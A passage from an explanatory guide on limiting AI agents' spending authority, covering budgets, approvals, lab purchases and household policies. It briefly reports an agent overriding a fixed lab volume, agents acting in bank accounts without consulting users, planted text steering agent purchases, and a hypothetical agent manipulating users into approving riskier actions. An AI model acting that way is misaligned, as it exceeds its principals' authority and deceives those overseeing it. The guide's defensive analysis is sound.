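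However, a record may be clean only because nobody noticed the mistakes. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the upper estimate of p doubles. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 150 payments with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of about 15%. Before relaxing approvals, a principal should check a sample of past payments, comparing each receipt with the request and with what arrived.

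A record also covers only the kinds of payment that the agent has made. A hundred correct grocery orders are little evidence of how it would book a flight, and no evidence of how it would respond to a fraudster. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A record without errors might make that persuasion easier.

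These objections apply more strongly to the total cap than to the approval threshold. The threshold depends on p, so a verified record is a good reason to ask less often about similar payments to the same payees. The cap limits exposure, which doesn't depend on p. A principal who could afford to lose only $300 before the agent made 150 good payments can still afford to lose only $300 afterwards, so the cap should rise only if the task needs more money and the principal can bear the larger loss.

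The record can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may work. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate, although the developer could renew it more quickly after a minor update. A principal can apply the same rule by restoring the earlier approval threshold whenever the provider changes the model, then relaxing it again after checking a new sample of payments.

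## Setting the authority of a research assistant

A research assistant's purchases can range from a two-cent database query to a laboratory experiment. A spending limit that suits one may be useless for the other, so the principal should start by listing the purchases the work might require.

### What a research assistant buys

The sizes in the table are mostly rough estimates because prices vary widely. Agents' payments for online services are often under $1 and can be fractions of a cent, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks, a US company that runs robotic laboratories, sells experiments from $39 a run.

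| Purchase | Typical size and frequency | Whose money | Can the principal recover it? | Harm beyond the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paywalled articles and data | $10 to several hundred dollars, a few times per project | A department, grant or client | Seldom after the download | Breach of a licence; exposure of personal data |
| Calls to paid services | Under $1, up to thousands of times | Whoever funds the wallet or account | Seldom | Wrong data in the results; queries that reveal unpublished work |
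| Computing time | $1 to hundreds of dollars per job, often daily | Whoever holds the cloud account | Not once the agent has used it | A forgotten machine that outsiders can misuse |
| Laboratory materials and experiments | From $39 per run, often in batches | A grant or company | Sometimes for unopened goods, never for used ones | Injury, contamination or deliberate misuse |
| Payments to human participants | A few dollars each, to dozens or hundreds of people | Usually a grant | Hardly ever | Loss of privacy; distress; research without proper consent |

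The person who instructs the agent often doesn't own the money it spends. A grant may cover data but not equipment, so even a useful purchase can break its terms. Whoever approves a payment therefore needs to have authority over the account and understand the research.

Payments to participants need particular care. A survey that pays 200 people $3 each costs only $600, but an agent could use it to collect medical histories without the ethics review that a university would normally require. Participants who finish a badly designed survey have still earned their $3, so the principal shouldn't try to get it back.

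### A budget for each session

Amazon's AgentCore Payments lets developers give an agent a small budget for online services. It has been generally available since August 18, 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). A preview began in May. The agent pays in stablecoins, for instance through x402, the standard for paying a web server directly. Setting up and using a budget takes five steps.

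1. The person whose money the agent will spend opens a wallet with Coinbase or with Stripe's Privy service, and adds funds by card or from another wallet. This happens on the wallet company's own screen, so the agent never sees the card number.
2. The same person separately permits the agent to sign payments. As AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* explains, a Coinbase permission lasts 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, whereas a Privy permission lasts until the person revokes it.
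3. The developer opens a payment session with a maximum amount and an expiry time, such as $100 and 60 minutes.
4. Before it signs a payment, AgentCore checks how much of the budget remains. It rejects any payment that would exceed the cap.
5. AgentCore records each payment attempt, including those that it refused or that failed. The developer can set an alarm that goes off if the agent spends unusually fast.

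The model can't raise the spending cap, but there is a cap only if the developer sets one. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes the budget as optional. Without a budget, only the expiry time and the wallet's balance limit spending.

The cap also covers only one session. If the developer's software opened a new $100 session whenever the previous one ran out, the agent could empty the wallet. The principal should keep no more in the wallet than the whole project needs, and require a person to open each new session. AWS lists no separate cap for a single payment, so a server that raised its price could take the entire session budget at once unless the developer added a rule against this.

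Usage-based pricing creates another risk, because the principal has to rely on the seller's measurement of what the agent used. Under a scheme called "upto", the agent agrees to a maximum price and the seller then charges for actual use, which suits computing jobs whose cost nobody knows beforehand. AWS accepts no responsibility for the payments or for disputes about them, and tells its customers to add safeguards such as human oversight where appropriate.

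### What another $300 would buy

A cap limits what a project can cost, but it doesn't help the principal decide how much the research is worth. In mathematics experiments from September 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An attempt ended when the agent produced a proof or disproof that software could verify, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours.

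In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), software around the agent counted the cost of running the model and stopped the attempt when it reached the budget limit. The agent could look up how much time and money it had left. It had no internet access, so it couldn't buy anything else.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt. A principal who would pay only $5,000 for a solution should not have funded the attempts, but nobody knew the success rate until the money had been spent.

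Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, and solved three more problems. One solution cost $363. That attempt would have looked like any other failure if Epoch had stopped it at $300. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solution. In total, Epoch spent more than $220,000 to solve five problems.

Releasing the money in stages can help if a person can judge partial progress. A researcher who has bought rent data for 120 of 600 addresses can check its accuracy before paying for the rest. A half-finished proof is much harder to assess, so the principal may have to cap spending at an amount they can afford to lose.

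Waiting can also save money. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Someone who spent $300 on one of these problems in September could have read the answer for free a month later.

The $300 limit also failed. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. When the software had counted $300, the agent had actually spent $545 to $572. Epoch later corrected the scores by excluding a solution that had cost $405. A principal can avoid such overspending by also keeping only a limited prepaid balance with the provider, because the provider deducts its actual prices.

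### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In a trial that began in 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design real experiments but not buy the materials. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses cell extracts instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they divided the work.

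For each plate of tiny wells, GPT-5 decided which ingredients to combine and in what amounts, and it used the results to plan the next round. Software then checked each design against fixed rules on plate layout, control samples, number of repeats, ingredients in stock and permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the materials, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

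GPT-5 could use its laboratory notes to ask for new ingredients. It suggested so many that the researchers asked it to rank them, and then obtained the ones they could find for sale. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not commercially available, but several of the ingredients the researchers obtained ended up in the best recipes.

Over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different recipes. The cheapest produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another research team had recently reported. These figures cover the ingredients of the reaction, not the robots, the staff or the thousands of less successful recipes. People also contributed to the improvement by refining the cell extract and the DNA during the trial, and by giving GPT-5 the other team's paper shortly before a large jump in performance. The researchers worked for the two companies whose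 products they were testing.

OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American that GPT-5 set the amount of water in one experiment to a negative number while trying to fit in as many new ingredients as it could. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem but ran the experiment anyway, with a slightly larger total volume than specified. Smith and colleagues describe what is probably the same plate somewhat differently, saying that GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, and that the total exceeded the 20-microlitre limit.

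They then added a rule to catch this error. The plate was one of only two seriously flawed ones they found. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. Both plates had passed the software's checks because nobody had thought to write rules against these mistakes.

Such checks have to happen before the robots start. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory can't undo a step that uses up reagents or contaminates a well. The paper proposes software that checks a planned experiment against the state of the instruments and the safety rules, and keeps checking while the experiment runs.

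### University purchasing rules

Universities already have rules for people who spend research money, but they differ in how much freedom they allow. At the University of California, Irvine, the School of Biological Sciences' *UCIBuy Purchasing Guidelines/Workflow* (2025) requires the lead researcher to approve orders above $5,000 from the university's online catalogue, while the Department of Molecular Biology and Biochemistry's guide of the same title (2026) requires approval for every order.

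The school dropped the approval step for purchases under $5,000 to speed them up. UC Irvine's *Purchasing Requests* says the school now assumes that laboratory staff are authorised to buy and will consult the lead researcher when they need to. This is reasonable for an employee who knows the laboratory and has to answer for a bad purchase, but an agent may not recognise when it ought to ask, and it can't be disciplined. For any purchase large enough for a person to notice, the department's rule is a better starting point.

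However, this process would be far too slow for two-cent queries. A procurement analyst, a finance analyst and the central purchasing office review each order, even when the lead researcher doesn't have to. Under the guides, staff should allow up to two weeks for catalogue orders and four weeks for others.

Universities often give staff a card with limits for small purchases. University of San Francisco's *Purchasing Card Policy* sets a standard limit of $1,000 per transaction, $2,500 a month and twelve transactions a day. UC Riverside's *Procurement Card (PCard)* allows up to $10,000 per transaction and 99 transactions a day. A limit on the number of payments is especially useful for agents, because few people would make 99 purchases in a day but an agent stuck in a loop could make them within minutes. The limit has to match the work, since a limit of twelve payments a day would also stop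 an agent that legitimately needs 300 paid queries.

A researcher shouldn't simply give the agent a university card. UC Irvine allows only the cardholder to use a card, and revokes it if anyone else does.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no one person controls a purchase from the request to the final check. Someone who could order goods, approve the order and confirm the delivery could hide a mistake or a theft. Under Columbia University's *Purchasing Card Policy*, the colleague who matches a cardholder's charges to receipts can't buy with that card, and another person must approve the purchases. At UC Riverside, the reviewer can't be the cardholder's subordinate, who might hesitate to question a superior.

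A research assistant can propose a purchase and, within limits, make it. It shouldn't be able to approve its own requests, raise its budget or keep the only record of what it spent. AgentCore supports this separation through access roles. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a role that sets budgets but can't make payments, and a separate payment role that can't raise budgets. A developer who gives the agent credentials for both roles removes this protection.

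Having a second agent check the purchases provides only weak separation. If the research assistant starts the second agent and writes its instructions, the second agent is in effect a subordinate. It may also share the research assistant's blind spots, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop shared those of the agent it supervised.

### Should a research assistant be able to pay at all?

Some principals may decide that a research assistant needs no payment tool, because it can submit a purchase request instead. UC Irvine's *Purchase Request Form* (2025), for example, has fields for the supplier, the amount, the account to charge, a description of the purchase and its purpose, and a signature. An agent can fill in everything except the signature. GPT-5 obtained its new ingredients in a similar way.

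The main advantage is safety. Planted text can make the agent submit a bad request, but a person still has to approve it before any money moves. The person may also know that the library already has the article.

The argument for letting the agent pay is that approving a purchase can cost more than the data. If each review takes $1 of a person's time, approving 300 two-cent queries one by one costs $300, while the queries cost $6. An agent also finds many of its sources as it works, so it could wait overnight for permission to look up one figure. AWS, which has a service to sell, makes a similar case for automatic payments.

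A single request can cover all 300 queries, which answers the point about cost. A person could approve $6 for one data service and add it to a prepaid account. But the agent would then spend the balance without further approval, so it would still have a payment tool, with a $6 limit. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, though they still differ over large purchases and unfamiliar suppliers.

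Requests are better for large purchases, because these are infrequent enough for a person to review properly and the agent gains little by skipping the review. A small prepaid allowance is better for frequent queries to a known supplier. An agent that only summarises free sources needs neither.

Unfamiliar suppliers are harder to deal with because finding new sources is part of the agent's job. During the preview, AWS offered a directory of more than 10,000 services that agents could pay. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* says AWS has since reduced this to a selected list, based on factors such as "social proof", availability and the quality of the descriptions. None of these factors shows that a supplier's data are accurate. A principal could let the agent spend up to 50 cents on a sample from a new supplier, then require approval before it buys more.

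### Orders that need checks at any price

No approval threshold is low enough to make hazardous biological and chemical orders safe, because dangerous materials can be cheap. These orders need a human check and a supplier check, because each can catch problems the other misses.

Planted text could cause an agent at a respected university to order a dangerous DNA sequence. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer's identity and compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. The order would pass the identity check because the university account is genuine. A researcher reviewing the order could see that no project needs this DNA and ask whether the laboratory has the permits and equipment to handle it.

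But the researcher may not recognise a dangerous sequence from its letters, or may be the person who wants to misuse it. In either case, the supplier's comparison may stop the order. Suppliers can miss a dangerous order split among several companies, so the laboratory also needs a single record of everything the agent has requested.

Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded a company that develops AI for laboratories, recommends telling an agent to get human approval for any action not in its protocol. He told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that the risk of an AI system causing physical harm appears relatively low because people still carry out many of the physical steps. But Cong's instruction isn't a hard limit, so the laboratory should also make sure the agent has no account it could use to order hazardous materials.

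The people who carry out the physical steps reduce the risk only if they stop suspicious orders. Ginkgo's technicians adjusted the impossible recipe and ran it, which saved the experiment and was harmless because it involved a fluorescent protein. A technician with the same habit might fix a strange order for something dangerous instead of questioning it.

Some institutions already restrict purchases by category. Kapiolani Community College's *P Card Unallowable Purchases* bars staff from buying explosives or narcotics with purchasing cards, and requires them to obtain ethyl alcohol through the chemistry department. An agent's payment software can block the same categories. It should also block automated laboratory runs that nobody has reviewed, because a $39 run includes both buying the materials and using them.

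### A policy for a $150 project

Suppose a housing charity asks a research assistant to compare rents in three cities. The charity expects the assistant to need a $40 dataset, two journal articles at $30 each, 600 address lookups at two cents each, and ten computing jobs at $1.50 each. These cost $127 in all, so the charity limits total spending to $150 and adopts the following policy.

| Rule | Setting |
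|---|---|
| Total cap | $150 in a prepaid balance, with automatic top-up off |
| Expiry | 14 days after the project starts |
| Permitted suppliers | One data vendor, two publishers, one address service and one computing provider, each identified by its account number |
| Approval threshold | A person approves any payment above $2 |
| Allowance for smaller payments | $20 in total, until a person reviews the spending and renews it |
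| Price limit | 10 cents per address lookup |
| Failed deliveries | The software blocks a supplier after five charged requests in a row without an answer |
| Forbidden purchases | Subscriptions, gift cards, laboratory materials, personal data about named people, and payments to research participants or other wallets |
| Records | The payment software logs every request, and a colleague who didn't approve the purchases compares the receipts with the files |

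If everything goes to plan, the project needs four reviews: one for the dataset, one for each article and one to renew the allowance. At two minutes each, they take eight minutes. The $2 threshold is lower than the approval formula would give, but it adds few reviews because every planned purchase is well below or well above it.

On a normal day, the agent asks to buy the dataset. Its request lists the price, the vendor's account number, the cities and dates covered, and the free sources the agent has already tried. A researcher looks at the vendor's sample and approves the $40. The agent then spends $2.40 on 120 address lookups and $1.50 on one computing job without asking anyone.

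In the afternoon, the agent asks to buy the first article. The researcher finds a free copy on the author's website, refuses the payment and gives the agent the file. By evening the agent has spent $43.90, which leaves $106.10 of the total and $16.10 of the allowance.

At 11 p.m., the address service develops a fault. It charges for each lookup but returns only a "try again" message, so the agent retries every second. The payment software counts the message as an answer, so the rule on failed deliveries doesn't stop the loop. The agent uses up the allowance after 805 requests, a little over 13 minutes. The payments then stop, and the software alerts the researcher.

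The researcher doesn't have to wake up, because the allowance won't renew until somebody reviews the log. The loop has cost $16.10 and left $90 in the balance. The rest of the project should cost $53.10, so the agent can still finish it once the researcher fixes the problem or finds another address service.

If the $150 total cap had been the only limit, the loop would have spent the remaining $106.10 in about 88 minutes and ended the project. With automatic top-up and no other limit, it would have cost $720 by nine the next morning.

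None of these rules would detect rents that are plausible but wrong. The researcher could check 20 of the first 120 addresses against current listings before the agent looks up the other 480. If the rents are unreliable, the charity will have spent only $2.40 on them and can look for a better source.

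## Setting the authority of a personal assistant

The charity's research assistant made five kinds of purchase, all for one report. A personal assistant may have to order milk, school shoes and a flight in the same afternoon, and a mistake with the flight can cost a hundred times as much as a mistake with the milk. No single limit suits all three, so it makes sense to divide the spending into classes and give the agent different authority in each.

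### Seven kinds of personal spending

How much control of money a personal assistant should have depends mainly on how well it can know what the person wants and whether the person can get the money back.

| Spending | How well the agent can know the person's wishes | Is the payment reversible? | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat groceries | Well, from past orders | Partly; shops refund missing or spoiled items | Pay alone under a weekly cap |
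| One-off goods | Fairly well for a light bulb, poorly for a gift | Usually, if the shop accepts returns | Pay alone for small sums, ask above them |
| Travel | Poorly, because people leave much unsaid | Depends on the fare; often at a cost | Pay after a person approves the whole itinerary |
| Subscriptions | Well for existing ones, poorly for new ones | Cancelling stops later payments but seldom refunds earlier ones | Ask before starting or cancelling one |
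| Bills to known payees | Well; the payee and usual amount are on record | Slowly; an overpayment often becomes a credit | Pay alone if the bill is close to the usual amount |
| Transfers to new payees | Poorly; the agent can't tell who owns the account | Seldom | Prepare the details; a person makes the transfer |
| Investing or borrowing | Poorly; it depends on plans and tolerance for loss | A sale can lock in a loss, and a loan has to be repaid | Advise only |

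Groceries are the easiest class of purchase because the agent has dozens of past orders to copy, and the wrong yoghurt costs little. The agent has less information to guide it when buying one-off goods. Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping* describes asking Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, for a gift to make a husband's yard work easier. He already owned many of the items Muse suggested. Muse had paused to show the choices before buying, so the mistake cost nothing.

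The first payment on a subscription is a poor guide to its total cost, and cancelling one can do more damage than continuing to pay. An agent told to cut monthly costs might cancel the $3 storage plan that holds the family's photographs. Bills, by contrast, are money the household already owes, and many people pay them by automatic debit, so the agent is most useful for noticing problems such as a water bill that has doubled.

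A personal assistant should have the least authority over borrowing, because borrowing lets it lose money the person doesn't have yet. It can still compare loans and explain their terms.

### What the products allow in late 2026

Walmart has published the clearest controls. On October 21, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, the Agent Gateway for connecting outside agents, and new terms for those agents. An Agent Profile is a separate profile for one AI assistant within the customer's Walmart account. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, the customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. The agent's orders appear separately from the customer's own, and the customer can delete the profile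 at any time. The agent never gets access to the card data, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

Muse began buying through the gateway in late November. etailment's *Walmart* (2026) explains that the customer signs in on Walmart's own page, returns to the conversation with Muse, and sets a spending limit when the first item goes into the basket. Muse can then buy items within that limit using a card saved in the Walmart account, though Walmart may still require approval. A customer should check whether the limit applies to each order or to a running total. Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase by an agent. The Muse connection is an invitation-only beta, which Walmart can suspend at any time.

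The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way* reported that Walmart had earlier planned to sell inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, an OpenAI feature. Walmart now offers ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Muse the same gateway, so the customer's profile would determine when any of them has to ask the customer. Gemini's earlier shopping feature could add products from the chat to an existing Walmart basket, according to RetailWire.

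Other companies put the confirmation in different places:

- With Amazon's price-triggered purchases, the customer approves in advance, perhaps weeks before the assistant buys anything.
- Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet in October, an agent that works across a user's connected apps and makes online purchases with the user's approval.
- Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets browser agents fill in the checkout, but the buyer must confirm the total on the page, according to AI Central's *The Alexa Exception*.

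Several shops have withdrawn agents' access altogether. AI Central reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20 and later extended the block to agents from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse's shopping feature, but Meta declined, according to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*. Amazon also said that Muse might capture customers' login details. Meta replied that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details.

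Kohl's and United Airlines also block outside agents, as Blaze Media (2026) reports, and eBay forbids them to buy without its permission. Walmart, however, says in Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that its checks for human visitors stopped Muse unintentionally. The law is unsettled. In August, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity over its shopping agent, but the case continues.

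A shop may refuse a purchase that a person has authorised. The agent should then stop and report the refusal. Handing the agent a password so it can complete the purchase anyway would give it far more power than the errand needs.

### The dispute over bank accounts

On October 22, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that major US banks had detected unapproved AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a login, which most banks prohibit. In others, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions.

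The sources were unnamed bank executives and other people familiar with the matter. They also told Mills that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, which weakens the claim that some agents acted independently. A bank that sees an unexpected request has no record of what the customer told the agent. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

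Mills later played down the more alarming reading in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying that the agents were largely following users' instructions and had not hacked or drained accounts. One agent had called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports establish no financial losses.

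The banks' response is better documented than the problem. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* gives these details:

- JPMorgan Chase moved to block agents that use customers' logins.
- Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but approved data services can still read account information.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks Muse and other agents, and is building a connection through which they could read balances but not move money.
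- Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, according to Axios's sources.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. He said in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* that there were few because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives.

David Sacks, whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, argued that banks should support agents that act for a user. He said sharing a login may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. He pointed to American Express as a model. Its authorised connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He called read-only permission a sensible interim step and said full access with a customer's login carries a different kind of risk.

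JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, argued for blocking agents. He told investors that some transfer funds by using shared logins and reading the bank's web pages, methods he called "not secure". Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account. Banks also have a commercial interest in deciding which software reaches their customers, and AI companies have a commercial interest in reaching those customers.

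The two sides nearly agree on what to do now, since most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that Muse reaches bank data through services such as Plaid. Some users give Plaid their bank login, while others approve the connection on the bank's own site. The second way is safer because the bank knows about the connection and the customer doesn't reveal a password.

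A household loses little by limiting the agent to read-only access to its bank account, because a card can pay for groceries, goods, travel, subscriptions and most bills. The agent would need to move money from the account mainly for transfers and investments, which are the payments it is least fit to make alone. Read-only access still carries a risk, because a fraudster who tricks the agent into revealing past payments could then impersonate someone the household has paid, such as its plumber.

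### Cardholders, employees and attorneys

Walmart compares an Agent Profile to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The comparison fits the payment well, because the main cardholder generally owes whatever the extra cardholder spends and can remove that person later. But the extra cardholder is usually a partner or a child, who knows whether the freezer is full and has to face the main cardholder after wasting $200. An agent has no such stake in the result, and it doesn't know what the household already has unless someone tells it.

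An employee's expense card has more formal checks. The employee keeps receipts, a manager checks them against the employer's rules, and the employer can demand repayment or dismiss someone who cheats. An agent can produce receipts more reliably than most employees, but nobody can make it repay anything, and at home there is often no second person to read the receipts.

A power of attorney gives the most authority. This legal document lets one person manage another's money and sometimes their house and investments. In the United States, the appointed person generally has to act loyally, stay within the powers granted, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records. A court can order them to account for their spending and repay what they took. In many states they can't give the owner's money away unless the document expressly permits it. Software isn't a legal person, so nobody can appoint an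 AI agent in this way or sue it for disloyalty.

These differences justify giving an agent tighter limits than a trusted person in the same role would have. A partner may carry a card with a $10,000 limit because affection, embarrassment and the law all restrain how they use it, whereas the limit itself has to be the main restraint on an agent.

### Assistants that sellers pay

Limits replace loyalty less well than they replace an assistant's other duties. An assistant whose maker earns money from sellers can recommend the product that earns the maker the most, and the purchase will still pass every check on price and payee. Abhishek Bora, who runs digital growth at the retailer All Star Elite, predicted to Digiday that brands would pay agents for "sponsored consideration", meaning a place among the products the agent considers. Digiday doesn't report that Muse sells such places.

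The gateway already gives the seller a large part in choosing what to buy. *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a Walmart release in which Muse passes the shopping list to Walmart, and "Walmart then does the shopping". This can work well for finding a customer's usual milk without revealing their full purchase history to Meta. But Walmart has no reason to tell the customer if another shop sells the same television for $40 less.

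Amazon also has a conflict of interest. It blocks rivals' agents while its own Buy for Me feature shops on other brands' websites, and EMARKETER notes that Amazon is reluctant to hurt its advertising business. An agent that goes straight to the best product doesn't need to look at adverts. Amazon's concern about stolen logins may be sincere, but the block also keeps customers with an assistant Amazon controls.

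People seem to care whether an assistant acts in their interest. EMARKETER cites a YouGov poll in which 42% of US adults said they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best price. No product described here offers that guarantee.

Suppose an assistant steers a household towards groceries that cost 6% more. On $660 of groceries over four weeks, the household would spend about $40 extra, spread over a hundred items and well inside the cap. The payment software can catch some of this by comparing the price of each repeat item with the last price paid and prompting the person to review any rise above, say, 10%. For an expensive purchase, the person can ask a second assistant, from an unconnected company and with no payment tool, to look for a better offer.

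### People who need tighter limits

Some people are at more risk from an agent's purchases than others. A person with early dementia may order the same coat three times, and someone who gambles may ask at night for money they would refuse themselves during the day. Such people may also find it harder to recognise fraud. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026), Laura Spiekerman, co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Alloy, says that AI is making fraud both convincing and cheap. Her company profits from concern about fraud, but producing a well-written false invoice no longer takes much skill.

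Separating the power to stop spending from the power to spend is better than letting a relative control a person's agent. The relative's control would protect the person from strangers, but the relative could block purchases, read every order or spend the money.

Suppose Ruth, who is 79 and has begun to forget what she has ordered, wants an agent to buy her groceries. While she is well enough to decide, she sets a limit of $60 a week. She can lower it at once, but an increase takes 72 hours to take effect, which gives her time to reconsider and makes it harder for a caller to rush her. Her son gets an alert when the software refuses a payment, and he can pause the agent, but he can't raise the limit, buy anything or see what is in the basket. If Ruth later loses the ability to decide for herself, someone with a power of attorney can take over, subject to the legal duties it carries.

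Couples who share an account need a similar separation. If one partner sets up the agent and holds the only login, that partner can monitor and restrict what the other buys. Each adult should have a separate profile and card. Either partner should be able to pause shared spending, but both should have to approve any increase in a shared limit. An agent that answers questions about a joint account can also reveal to one partner that the other has paid a deposit on a flat in order to leave. Separate profiles don't prevent this, because the payment appears on the joint statement. Private spending therefore needs a private account that the shared agent can't read.

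### A policy for one household

Maya and Tom have two children and a joint budget. They adopt the following policy for their shared assistant. The sums are illustrative.

| Spending | What the agent may do alone | What an adult decides |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Spend up to $170 in any seven days at two supermarkets | Anything above that |
| Small goods | Spend up to $40 per order and $100 in any 30 days at five shops | Larger orders and new shops |
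| Bills | Pay four named companies up to 15% above the average of the last three bills, and $400 in any 30 days | Higher bills and changed payment details |
| Travel | Search and compare | The whole itinerary, with dates, total and cancellation terms |
| Subscriptions | List them | Every new one and every cancellation, shown at its yearly cost |
| Transfers, investments and loans | Read balances and advise | Everything, in the bank's own app |
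| Messages | Write drafts | Any message that accepts a price or sends a payment code |

All of it goes on a separate credit card with a $2,500 limit. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, suggests a separate checking account with a limited balance instead. The account would cap the loss more tightly, but Maya and Tom prefer the card because it gives them better rights to dispute a charge.

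Each of the eleven sellers has its own virtual card number. Payment software outside the model holds the numbers, adds up the orders and compares the bills. A twelfth number covers purchases that an adult has approved. Its limit is zero until an adult approves a purchase, and returns to zero after one payment. Maya and Tom remove their saved cards from every shop account the agent can open.

The agent can spend at most $670 a week without asking: $170 on groceries, $100 on small goods and $400 on bills. The $400 for bills can only go to companies the household already pays. Maya or Tom reads the list of payments every Sunday.

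In a normal week, the agent makes six payments without anyone having to do anything. For example, on Monday it orders groceries for $146. On Tuesday it pays a water bill of $48, close to the average of $46. On Wednesday it buys light bulbs and a phone charger for $23.

On Thursday the agent finds school shoes for $62 and asks for approval. The screen shows the shop, the size, the delivery date and the last day for returns, and Tom approves. On Friday the electricity bill is $139. The average is $118, and the agent can pay up to $135.70 without approval, so the software asks for approval and explains in one line that the bill covers a cold month. Maya checks the meter reading and approves. On Saturday the agent spends another $19 on groceries. The week's spending comes to $437, of which an adult approved $201.

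#### A misunderstood request

The next week, Tom writes "we're out of pods", meaning coffee pods. The agent finds that the family also buys laundry pods, last ordered two months ago, and buys a $36 box of them. Every rule permits the purchase. The household can return the box or use it, so the mistake causes some inconvenience and perhaps a postage charge.

Maya then asks the agent to double the groceries because her parents are staying. She means only this week, but the agent changes the regular order. The total rises from $146 to $292, which exceeds the cap, so the software holds the order for her approval. She sees the total she expected and taps approve without noticing the words "repeats weekly". Her approval covers one payment, so the following Monday the software holds the second $292 order too. By then her parents have gone home, and she corrects the regular order.

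#### A fraudulent invoice

An email that appears to come from the electricity company says that last month's payment failed and asks for $131 to be sent to a new bank account. The agent treats the email as genuine because the name, logo and customer's address are right. The amount is below $135.70, so a rule based only on the size of the bill would have allowed the payment.

The payment fails because the account isn't one of the four on the list and the agent has no tool for bank transfers. The agent can only report that a bill has arrived with changed payment details. The fraud could still succeed if Tom trusted the agent's summary and made the transfer himself, so the alert leaves out the new account number and tells him to contact the company through the number on an old bill. He does, and learns that the household owes nothing.

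If the fraudster asked for $39 by card instead, the card issuer would decline the payment, because his shop isn't on the virtual card's list. He might do better by persuading the agent to buy a gift card from a listed shop, since card issuers usually can't see which items are bought. The rule on messages would then stop the agent from sending him the gift card's code, provided that software enforces the rule. If the rule failed, he could get at most $270 in a week, the combined cap for groceries and small goods.

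### Does asking defeat the purpose?

The strongest objection to a policy like this is that a person who has to keep confirming purchases might as well make them without an assistant. Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar, wants an assistant to ask permission every time it handles his money, though he accepts that this might defeat some of the appeal.

Maya and Tom's numbers make it possible to test the objection. Over four weeks, the agent makes 22 purchases for $1,942:

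| Purchases | Number | Total | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 8 | $660 | 0 |
| Bills | 4 | $342 | 1, for $139 |
| Small goods | 6 | $90 | 0 |
| Larger goods | 3 | $210 | 3 |
| One trip | 1 | $640 | 1 |

The agent asks five times, and those five requests cover $989, just over half of the money. The other 17 purchases go through without interrupting anyone.

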